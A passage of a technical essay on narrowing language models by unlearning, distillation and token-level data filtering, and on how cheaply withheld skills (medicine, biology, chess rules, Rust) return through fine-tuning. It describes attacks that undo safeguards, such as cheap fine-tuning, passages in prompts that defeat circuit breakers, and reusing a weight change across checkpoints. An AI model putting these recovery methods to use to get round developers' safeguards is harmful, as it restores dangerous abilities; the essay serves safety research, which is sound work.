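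At one billion parameters, a model trained on filtered data needed about 100,000 tokens to learn the missing skill, and adding RMU after training raised this to 150,000. Suppression during pretraining raised it to 2.1 million, with only a small loss of general ability. The advantage over filtering grew with model size. Suppressed models needed 3 times as many tokens as filtered ones at the smallest size and 20 times as many at the largest. A skill can therefore be harder to teach to a suppressed model than to one that never saw it. However, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. On medical questions, the suppressed model lost its advantage over a finer kind of filtering by the end of a longer attack.

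### Leaks through the teacher's predictions

A student learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to every possible next token, which can reveal more than the text does. The researchers' post gives the example of a company with data centres in two cities, one of them secret. A developer removes every sentence that mentions the secret site but leaves a sentence about the other one. Given the words "The company's data centre is in", the teacher assigns a high probability to both cities, so the student learns about both.

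Something like this happened in a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, where the student still did well on the unwanted material even though the researchers had removed it from the text used for distillation. The same filtering worked much better with English and Korean, which rarely occur in the same contexts. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) also describes students that learned about subjects missing from their training data, although they easily forgot them when they moved on to other teachers.

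Removing the unwanted skill from the teacher first didn't always close this leak. When the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and then distilled that model into a new student, the student quickly relearned the ability. What a model knows about trees probably affects its predictions about parks, birds and picnics, so a teacher that never mentions trees may still pass on a lot about them. Programming could leak from a medical teacher in the same way, for example through its predictions about a dosing protocol written as a series of conditions. Korean may have been an unusually easy skill to remove.

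### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and other researchers described a stranger kind of leak, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. When the researcher fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, the copy becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

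Skills can pass this way too. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a small student image network recognised handwritten digits with 55 per cent accuracy on average after learning only from outputs unrelated to the digits. Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

Cloud and the others explained the effect by the shared starting weights. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. If Δ is small, the two models' outputs on any text differ by about J × Δ, where J measures how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. A training step that brings the outputs closer together changes the student's weights by roughly

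step ≈ η × Jᵀ × J × Δ

where η is the learning rate. The step's component in the direction of Δ is proportional to ‖J × Δ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves towards them, whatever the text is about. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this reasoning holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't cover a whole training run.

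Lee's essay cites subliminal learning as a reason to distil into fresh weights. It also points to a weakness in UNDO, whose student is a damaged copy of its teacher. From the formula for the damage,

Δ = α × (teacher's weights − β × N)

If α is small, so is Δ, and distillation should pull the student back towards the teacher's weights, which still hold the suppressed skill. This could happen even if the training text were entirely in English. If α is large, the approximation breaks down and the pull should be less reliable. This would help explain why small values of α gave less protection, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

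Findings differ on whether the effect occurs when all of a model's weights are trained. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, but not when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three other set-ups with models of seven or eight billion parameters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect with full training in a model of 160 million parameters. It is therefore unclear whether UNDO's students, whose weights are all trained, are safe from it.

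Tang and colleagues also found that a preference can pass from teacher to student without shared starting weights. When the student and teacher came from the same model, 97 per cent of the students trained on number lists had a stronger preference for the animal than every control, compared with 19 per cent when the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points for matching models and 0.8 for the others.

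When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as they do in Lee and colleagues' method, preferences passed between unrelated models about as well as between matching ones. However, these teachers' preferences had not been suppressed, and much of the transfer came from the probabilities of the animal names themselves. The transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left those names out of the training objective. A teacher that has thoroughly unlearned a skill shouldn't reveal it so directly. In relearning tests, Lee and colleagues found little sign of hidden skills in most of the students that started from random weights.

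Noise in the weights doesn't necessarily block the effect either. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same noise to the teacher and the student, and the preference passed on 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. They conclude that the signal travels through arbitrary details that the two networks share. UNDO adds noise only to the student, which should make the networks less alike. But with β at 0, as in the Gemma experiment, it adds no noise.

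### Distilling a specialist

Lee and colleagues removed one skill at a time and kept the rest, while a company narrowing a model wants the reverse. A commenter on their post suggested using UNDO to remove everything except accounting from a frontier model, leaving one that is "just an accountant" and would be confused by chemistry questions. One of the researchers replied that such a model would probably be better than one trained only on the desirable data, but warned that unwanted abilities don't always come from an identifiable set of unwanted data.

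A developer could combine the two lines of work by using Exclusive Unlearning to make a teacher that produces gibberish about everything except medicine, then distilling it into a student with random weights. This might fix Exclusive Unlearning's main weakness, which was that 400 everyday instructions undid much of its effect. But the teacher in that experiment still scored well above chance on school science, and its probabilities could pass that knowledge on to the student. The student would also have to learn ordinary language and reasoning from the teacher's medical answers, since the teacher's other outputs would be close to random.

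Distillation could weaken a model's medical skill in ways that an exam score doesn't show. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can copy a teacher's style of answering without copying how uncertain the teacher is. Students also pick up few of the specific examples their teachers have memorised. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that a comparable model trained without distillation had not, and its student inherited only 18 of them. This helps protect privacy if the examples are patients' records, but the student may lose useful knowledge if they describe rare drug interactions.

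## Leaving medicine out of the training data

A distilled student can pick up an unwanted skill from its teacher's predictions. Filtering the pretraining data avoids using a teacher, and UNDO and selective gradient masking were both judged against models trained on filtered data. How finely the data is filtered partly determines how little such a model learns about the removed subject and how easily someone can teach it that subject afterwards.

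Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine out of language models while leaving biology in. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to handle those subjects well enough to test. Building a medical assistant has the opposite goal but raises the same problem of separating two subjects that share words and facts. Rathi and Radford based the boundary on what medical exams cover, so they counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health, psychology, pregnancy or childcare.

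### Dropping documents, masking tokens, replacing tokens

Developers usually remove medical text by filtering whole documents. A classifier scores each web page, and the developer drops those that look medical. This is crude, because about 77 per cent of the documents in the training collection contained some medical tokens. The classifier flagged 18 per cent of all documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and leaves some medical text in the pages it keeps.

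A model can learn from small amounts of text on a subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from the occasional French sentences quoted in its English training pages.

Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered single tokens, in two ways. Suppose a hiking blog contains the sentence "We reached the lake by noon, but the doctor there suspected a torn ligament." With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence but gets no training in predicting the medical part:

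loss = −(1/N) × Σ mₜ × log p(token *t*, given all tokens before *t*)

where mₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The model still sees "torn ligament" when it predicts what comes next, so it may form some idea of what the phrase means. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder. The cost is that the remaining text makes less sense.

### Labelling tokens cheaply

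Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They took an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude describe and sort its features, and kept 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly, then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

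A model with nine billion parameters would take too much compute to run over the whole pretraining collection, so it labelled only about 8 million tokens, which were then used to train a classifier that needs much less compute. This classifier draws on two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides of a term such as "virus" help to show whether it is about disease or computers. An early version with 122 million parameters in total had an F1 score of 0.880, compared with 0.812 for a ready-made model three times its size. The final version scored 0.894.

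When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing everything that looks remotely medical, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything else. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40 per cent of the way through training.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

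Rathi and Radford trained series of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They summarise the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_ordinary

C_filtered is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C_ordinary is the computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The ratio used here is the inverse of the compute ratio that Roland and colleagues used for GRAM.

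For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the token-removal model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model that had received one seven-thousandth as much training. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, can reflect a moderate difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If ten times the computation cut an ordinary model's medical loss by 10 per cent, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about one and a half times as high. The figure also seems to rest on extrapolation. The largest model received very roughly a thousand times the computation of the smallest, so an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computation than the largest would be smaller than any in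 the series. The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned from the filtered data, not how much computation it would take to restore that knowledge. Someone who fine-tunes the model on medical papers can teach it much faster.

### Exams and patients' questions

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American licensing exam, confirming that they had learned very little medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss in medicine.

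The models' answers to common health questions show the difference between the methods more clearly. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the ordinary model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but listed the wrong bacteria. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

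These models were weak even without a filter, and the smaller ones were too weak for the exams to show whether filtering had an effect. A stronger model might work out more medicine from the biology left in its training data.

A model can learn to decline medical questions even after medicine is filtered out of its training data, though in Rathi and Radford's tests this depended on the filtering method. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused unfamiliar health questions about twice as often as the ordinary model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Medical questions were probably easy for it to recognise because they contained words it had hardly seen. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

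### Restoring the missing medicine

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until each matched the ordinary model's loss on such text. For comparison, they suppressed the medical knowledge of ordinary models with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal states.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had the highest medical loss, three times that of the token-removal model, but most of this difference disappeared within a few steps. Document filtering's small lead over RMU suggests that an ordinary filter may not be much harder to undo than unlearning.

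The filtered models also recovered, and larger models needed less data to do so relative to the amount they were pretrained on. Glarou and Jaggi repeated both kinds of filtering and reported how much data recovery took. The last two columns follow from their rule of about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens to undo document filtering | Tokens to undo token removal | Document filtering, per million pretraining tokens | Token removal, per million pretraining tokens |
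|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 58 | 71 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 27 | 40 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 12 | 17 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 5 | 11 |

Token removal lasted about twice as long as document filtering in the largest of these models, and nearly nine times as long in Rathi and Radford's largest. The two studies differ in model size and in how much text they filtered, so it isn't clear which ratio is more typical. Both are far smaller than the ratio between a 30-fold and a 7,000-fold slowdown.

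### More effective and easier to undo

Filtering works better on larger models, but reversing it takes a smaller share of their training data. Both can be true because the two measures make different comparisons. The slowdown compares a filtered model with an ordinary one, and that gap widens with size because ordinary models get much better at medicine as they grow, while filtered models improve only a little.

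Recovery depends on that distance and on how much the model learns from each new token. A larger filtered model learns more from a medical article because it has already learned more about language, biology and reasoning. In Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the number of tokens needed hardly changed with model size. The amount of pretraining data grew ninefold, so the tokens needed fell steeply as a share of it. A larger model also uses more computation to process each token. By a rough calculation, undoing the filter took about seven times as much computation in the largest model as in the smallest, so it became easier only relative to the computation used to build the model.

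The share doesn't always shrink as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that were pretrained without viral proteins. The larger models learned faster in fine-tuning, as the researchers had expected, but they had so much further to catch up that they needed more tokens than the small models. Every model had trained on the same amount of data, so the share also rose with size. Part of the fall in the medical experiments may therefore come from giving larger models more pretraining data.

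A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is far too little text to teach medicine. The fine-tuned models probably learned in part the style of PubMed articles, since they had been pretrained on educational web pages. Roland and colleagues similarly warn that a lower loss on scientific papers in their own tests could partly reflect citation patterns and section headings. Rathi and Radford measured only loss after fine-tuning, so their test doesn't show whether the restored models could pass a medical exam.

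### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested recovery with questions instead of loss and got a very different result. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological threats.

The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list, about 8 per cent of the main training collection. In a gentler version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training did.

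The researchers tested the filtered models' knowledge with the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on it, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on this version and showed no loss of general ability.

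The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of specialist papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, the method that redirects a model's internal states. It did not give the filtered models any knowledge of the missing subject, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover. Filtering is clearly more durable in this respect than Exclusive Unlearning, which lost much of its effect after 400 everyday instructions.

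The attack used about 3,000 times as much text as Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo document filtering. Their models were smaller and the subject was different, but the choice of test probably explains much of the gap, because matching the average loss on medical articles is easier than recalling the specific facts needed to answer a question. The choice of test could therefore change the reported amount of text needed for recovery by a factor of thousands.

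The computing needed to reverse this filter costs little either way. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount", and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost under 100 dollars for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to make.

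They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false documents about the subject to the training data. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models learned to guess better even from wrong biology.

Filtering may not suit every kind of ability. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. Programming involves both. A filter could keep a software library's function names out of a medical assistant, but not the habit of working through conditions and steps, which a model can also learn from recipes, tax forms and dosing protocols.

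### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This result isn't surprising, because filtering doesn't affect a model's ability to read. The test was also easy, because the passage contained the answer. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine several papers or carry out a long procedure, and a person who can find the right paper could often read it without the model's help.

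Even so, the result adds to the doubt about as-shipped claims, since a medical assistant that has never seen code might be able to write it with a programming manual in the prompt. The better the assistant is at following unfamiliar clinical guidelines, the more use it can probably make of the manual.

Models with circuit breakers often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the passage, which filtering alone couldn't achieve. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the passage.

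### A genome model without human viruses

Developers have already filtered the training data of some publicly released biological models. Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), learned from 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, much as a language model learns from text. NVIDIA, which helped build the model, says its training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. When prompted for these viruses, the model as released produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

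Because the weights are public, other researchers could test how well the exclusion lasts. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) both describe fine-tuning the model on material like that its developers had left out. Some of the missing ability returned, in some cases quickly. Wei and colleagues also found that the model's internal states held some relevant information before any fine-tuning, even though its outputs had suggested otherwise. A model can still infer things about an excluded subject from related data.

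Maiwald and colleagues point out that these tests had no version of Evo 2 trained without the exclusion for comparison, so the tests can't show what share of the lost performance was recovered. Their own protein models do have unfiltered counterparts, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost performance with a modest amount of computing.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such exclusions slow or deter misuse but do not block it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or the sensitive data as well, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into tiers of risk. Restricting data could make a filter much more durable when the data is rare and hard to produce. It would not stop someone from teaching code to a medical assistant trained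 without it, because anyone can download more than enough code.

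## How cheaply a withheld skill comes back: chess, molecules and code

If a medical assistant is trained without any code, the amount of code needed to teach it programming later depends partly on what else it has learned. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this effect in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld single skills from language models, restored the training signal at different points, and counted how much data each model needed to catch up. They worked mostly with chess, where a program can check every answer.

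### Withholding replies to check

A chess language model reads games as text, with one move per token, and learns to predict the next move. When a player's king is under attack (in check), the player must end the attack by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. The king is in check in about 7 per cent of positions in the training games, which came from the website Lichess.

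Marosi and Antal used loss masking, as Rathi and Radford did with medical tokens. They gave the model every game in full but did not train it to predict some or all of the replies to check. The share of replies kept in the loss is *f*, so *f* = 1 is ordinary training and *f* = 0 withholds the skill completely.

The experiment measured two quantities, competence and background loss. Competence is the probability the model gives to legal replies, as a share of the total it gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack. A competence of 0.8 means the model gives legal replies four times as much probability as those illegal moves. Background loss is the model's average prediction error on all the other moves, so it measures general progress at chess. Comparing models at the same background loss separates the effect of the missing replies from differences in overall ability.

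Keeping only a tenth of the replies delayed the skill. The models had to reach a clearly lower background loss before they were equally competent, and the delay was about the same for models with 10 million and 3 billion parameters. Dropping the same number of random moves caused no delay.

### How far a model falls behind

Marosi and Antal derived a formula for the gap. Let the odds be competence / (1 − competence). They assume that a model's prediction mixes what the replies teach with what the rest of the data teaches, which gives

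odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) belongs to a fully trained model and odds(0) to one that never trained on the replies, both at the same background loss. Now define the support *t* by t / (1 + t) = odds(0) / odds(1). It measures how much the rest of the data contributes, in units of what the replies themselves add. Dividing the equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives

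shift in log odds = ln((f + t) / (1 + t))

The unit of log odds is the logit, and losing one logit divides the odds by about 2.7.

Early in training, at a background loss of 2.8, the support was about 0.15. For a model that keeps a tenth of the replies, the formula then gives a shift of ln(0.25 / 1.15) = −1.53, which puts its odds at 22 per cent of the fully trained model's. By a background loss of 1.85, the support had dropped to about 0.015, so the shift is ln(0.115 / 1.015) = −2.18, or 11 per cent of the odds. With no replies, the formula gives 13 per cent at the earlier point and 1.5 per cent at the later one.

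The gap widens even though the untrained model keeps improving. Between those two stages, the untrained model's overall odds rose 1.5-fold while the fully trained model's rose fivefold, so the rest of the data contributed less in comparison. Larger models usually get further in training, which would explain why filtering out medicine affected them more.

The formula applies to one position at a time. Competence averaged over thousands of positions shifts only 55 to 67 per cent as much, because positions where the model is already nearly certain hardly change. After allowing for this, the formula predicted the results for 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.04 logits, without any adjustment to fit them. It was less accurate for most other skills. Typical errors were between 0.26 and 0.80 logits for the board game Othello, molecules and English grammar, and 1.7 logits for matching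 brackets, which means the predicted odds were off by a factor of more than five.

Much of the support came from closely related positions. In chess, a player who is not in check still can't make a move that exposes the king. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on positions where this rule matters, the support fell by 63 per cent, compared with 19 or 33 per cent when they withheld random groups of positions. A filter that also removes closely related subjects should therefore leave the model less related knowledge to use, but a medical assistant needs many of the subjects related to programming. Models can also reconstruct facts from scattered hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes models trained only on the results of individual coin flips that could then report whether the coin was biased.

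### What an untrained skill looks like

The chess model with no training on replies to check often ignored the check. At 64 million parameters, it put 48 per cent of its probability on moves that were illegal only because they left the king in check, compared with 2 per cent for the fully trained model.

It was much better at choosing among the legal replies. In positions with at least two, it ranked the player's actual move first 64 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the fully trained model and 30 per cent for chance.

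This model had still read replies to check as part of the games, so Marosi and Antal trained others only on games in which no check ever occurs, about one game in eleven. These models did nearly as well at picking the player's move from the legal replies. But picking a good move depends partly on general chess sense, and a harder test showed a larger gap. It used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap roles, so that the move that ends the check in one leaves the king attacked in the other. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move in both positions and score zero. The models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 to 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for the fully trained models.

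The untrained model had thus learned much about where the king is safe, but not that it had to act on this knowledge. When the training signal returned, the first million tokens moved a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check, without changing the ranking of the legal replies.

The same thing happened more abruptly with molecules. SMILES notation writes a molecule as a line of text and marks a ring with a pair of matching digits. In benzene, c1ccccc1, the second 1 closes the ring. A model with no training on closing digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004 and usually wrote another atom instead. Two training steps after the training signal for closing digits was restored, the probability was 0.36.

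### Recovery costs in chess

Marosi and Antal report the number of tokens needed to recover the skill as a share of the number that a new model of the same size needs to learn it from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) had used the same comparison to work out how much data pretraining saves in a later task.

The chess models counted as recovered once they put 60 per cent of their probability on legal replies to check. From the most advanced checkpoint of each training run, this took 0.10 to 0.78 per cent of the tokens needed when training from scratch. That figure leaves out 50 preparatory steps, which rebuilt the running averages of recent gradients used by the optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the weights. The saved checkpoints didn't include these averages. The preparatory steps used no examples of replies to check, but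 counting them raises the total to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent. Someone who downloads published weights would usually have to rebuild the averages too, but could do so with ordinary text.

The table follows one model with 64 million parameters as it improved. A new model of that size needed 110 million tokens.

| Training before the signal returned | Background loss | Tokens needed to recover | Share of the cost from scratch |
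|---|---|---|---|
| 97 million tokens | 2.21 | 12 million | 10.9 per cent |
| 193 million tokens | 1.88 | 1.0 million | 0.9 per cent |
| 644 million tokens | 1.62 | 0.27 million | 0.25 per cent |

At the last checkpoint, the model recovered in about two training steps. Only about 7 per cent of the tokens in those steps were replies to check, so fewer than 20,000 examples were enough.

These models, which had never trained on replies to check, still needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, starting from the same level. Marosi and Antal removed the skill from the trained models by unlearning, or by continuing the training without replies to check. Some unlearned models regained most of the skill within 12 steps of training that included no replies to check, while the never-trained models barely improved.

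If the filter lets even a few replies through, the withheld skill is easier to recover. Models that had trained on 3 per cent of the replies needed a quarter as much training to recover it as models that had trained on none.

### An arbitrary rule of equal difficulty

A model that has trained for longer might learn everything faster. To test this, Marosi and Antal made up a rule in which a fixed code replaces each correct reply with some other move, so that a particular king move might always become a particular rook move. This rule has the same statistical structure as the real one, but knowing the rest of chess doesn't help a model learn it. New models took almost exactly as long to learn the made-up rule as the real one.

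Starting from the same checkpoints, the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the arbitrary rule as the real one, and the difference grew as the models improved. At the last checkpoint of one of the smallest models, learning the real rule took 0.8 per cent of the tokens needed to learn from scratch, and learning the arbitrary one took about 10 per cent. General progress had therefore reduced the tokens needed to learn even a meaningless rule by a factor of about ten, and knowledge of chess reduced them by a further factor of about 13 for the real rule.

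A skill withheld from a narrowed model is therefore easier to recover when it fits well with what the model keeps. Programming is easier to recover in a model that can already follow conditional instructions than a company's private product codes, which are close to an arbitrary rule.

### Tenfold per logit

To predict the cost, Marosi and Antal looked at a comparable model trained on everything, at the point where its background loss matches the withheld model's. If that model's competence is already above the target level, the difference in log odds is the surplus. Across chess, web text and molecules, a single line fits the recovery cost fairly well:

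cost ≈ 0.30 × 10^(−0.97 × surplus)

With no surplus, recovering the skill takes about 30 per cent of the tokens needed to learn it from scratch. One logit of surplus reduces this to about 3 per cent, and two logits to 0.3 per cent. Individual results typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of about two. When each domain was fitted separately, the share fell about tenfold per logit in chess and web text but only fourfold in molecules.

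If the comparable model hasn't reached the target either, the model with the withheld skill first has to make the missing general progress. This happened in models with 7 billion parameters when researchers withheld the names of countries' capitals. Starting from the three earliest checkpoints, the models did not recover within the 592 million tokens allowed. Across the three latest, the training needed to recover fell from 15 to 1.8 per cent in one run and from 22 to 1.1 per cent in another.

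A model's score on the missing skill is a poor guide to how easily the skill can be restored. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that all scored near the bottom, to see whether they could predict which of the two would recover first. The surplus predicted the order correctly for 85 per cent of pairs, and the score for 53 per cent, barely better than chance. But to calculate the surplus, a developer has to train a second model with the skill left in.

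### Rust in a seven-billion-parameter model

In the experiment closest to narrowing a real product, Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text and code with 97 per cent of the programming language Rust filtered out. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for a model trained on the unfiltered data. The researchers then continued training the first model on the unfiltered data.

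Half of this gap closed after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1 per cent of what the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Rust makes up about 0.2 per cent of the data, so the filtered model had read only around 21,000 new tokens of Rust. But the filter had let through 259,000 Rust tokens earlier in training. If those count too, the filtered model needed 28 per cent as much Rust as the unfiltered one, rather than 2.1 per cent.

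The ability to write working code returned far more slowly. The researchers gave both models 212 programming tasks and checked how many answers compiled, meaning that the computer accepted them as valid Rust. The filtered model started at 18 per cent and the unfiltered one at 45. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model was still at 17 per cent, although more than three-quarters of the gap in predicting terms had closed. It reached 29 per cent after 252 million tokens and 37 per cent after 500 million, when the unfiltered model was at 41. For both models, fewer than 8 per cent of answers passed the tests for correctness.

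Experiments on smaller models cast some doubt on the main result. Twelve models with 20 to 300 million parameters were trained without any documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven closed half of the gap after training on 1.9 to 7.5 per cent of the subject's tokens, but this share didn't fall as the models grew, and the surplus didn't help to predict it. For whole subjects, then, there is good evidence that recovery takes little data, but little evidence that the amount needed falls as AI progresses.

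### Dangerous and complex skills

Replying to check is one short rule, but a dangerous skill usually has many parts, and practice on one part may not help with the others. This can happen even in chess. Marosi and Antal took a model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block. Its probability of making a legal move rose from 57 to 90 per cent when a knight gave check, but fell slightly, from 39 to 35 per cent, when blocking was the only legal reply. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in the genome model Evo 2, where retraining carried over easily to close relatives of the training material but only weakly to distant ones. Someone restoring a complex skill would probably need examples of each part.

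The results are also hard to reconcile with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models remained resistant to retraining on 305 million tokens of specialist biology papers. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055 per cent of the amount of text used in those models' pretraining, while the figure for their Rust model was 13 per cent. But the biology papers were all on the missing subject, and the 500 million tokens in the Rust experiment included only about 1.1 million tokens of Rust. The biology models therefore resisted more than 250 times as much relevant text. The likelier explanation is that exam questions about specialist biology depend on many separate facts that are missing from the rest of the data, whereas a model trained on other programming languages has already learned most of what Rust requires.

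If so, the relation between progress and recovery should hold best for skills that follow from general rules and worst for collections of rare facts. Programming mostly follows from general rules, as does much of planning and persuasion. Detailed laboratory knowledge is more mixed. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology in the training data of its open model gpt-oss, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that its biology scores were about what one would expect from its general ability. The rest of the data could have made up for the missing biology, or the filter may have left too much biology in.

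The 7-billion-parameter models were also far from fully trained. They used fewer than 4 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what O'Brien and colleagues used for models of similar size. The Rust result comes from a single run. It is not known how the relation behaves in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### A bound that is stated once

A company that promises how much training it would take to recover a withheld skill has to say which version of the model the promise covers. In the chess example, a promise of 12 million tokens would have been correct at the first checkpoint and 44 times too high at the last. Published weights don't improve by themselves, but the company's next version will be better, and a customer who keeps training the model on ordinary text may reduce the training needed, even if none of that text covers the withheld subject.

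Comparing each version with an ordinary model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the widening gap would make the filter seem to work better. The result also depends on what level of skill the company counts as recovery. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more data to recover, but they required each filtered model to match an unfiltered model of its own size, and that standard rises as models grow. Marosi and Antal used a fixed level. A fixed level is usually more relevant to misuse, since what an attacker needs from the model doesn't rise because better models exist.

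Experiments on models with up to 431 million parameters accurately predicted how far withholding the replies would set back models with 1.3 billion and 3 billion. A developer could use such forecasts to decide how strict a filter should be before paying for a large training run. The forecasts cover only the size of the setback, so the developer would still have to repeat the relearning test on every release.

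If a company releases successive versions of a model from one long training run, an attacker who restores a withheld skill in an early version may be able to restore it in later ones with the same change to the weights. Marosi and Antal restored the skill at one checkpoint of a 64-million-parameter chess model and saved the change in the weights, which was 1.5 per cent of their overall size. Adding that change to later checkpoints from the same run raised the probability of a legal reply to around 60 per cent or more in every case, without further training. The change did not restore the skill in a model from a different run.

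## Does a small parameter count limit what a model can do?

A promise about how much training would restore a withheld skill may not hold for the model's next version. A limit on the number of parameters seems more reliable, because fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, and anyone who has the file can count them. If a small model could do only a few things, a developer could narrow a medical assistant just by keeping it small.

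### Bits per parameter

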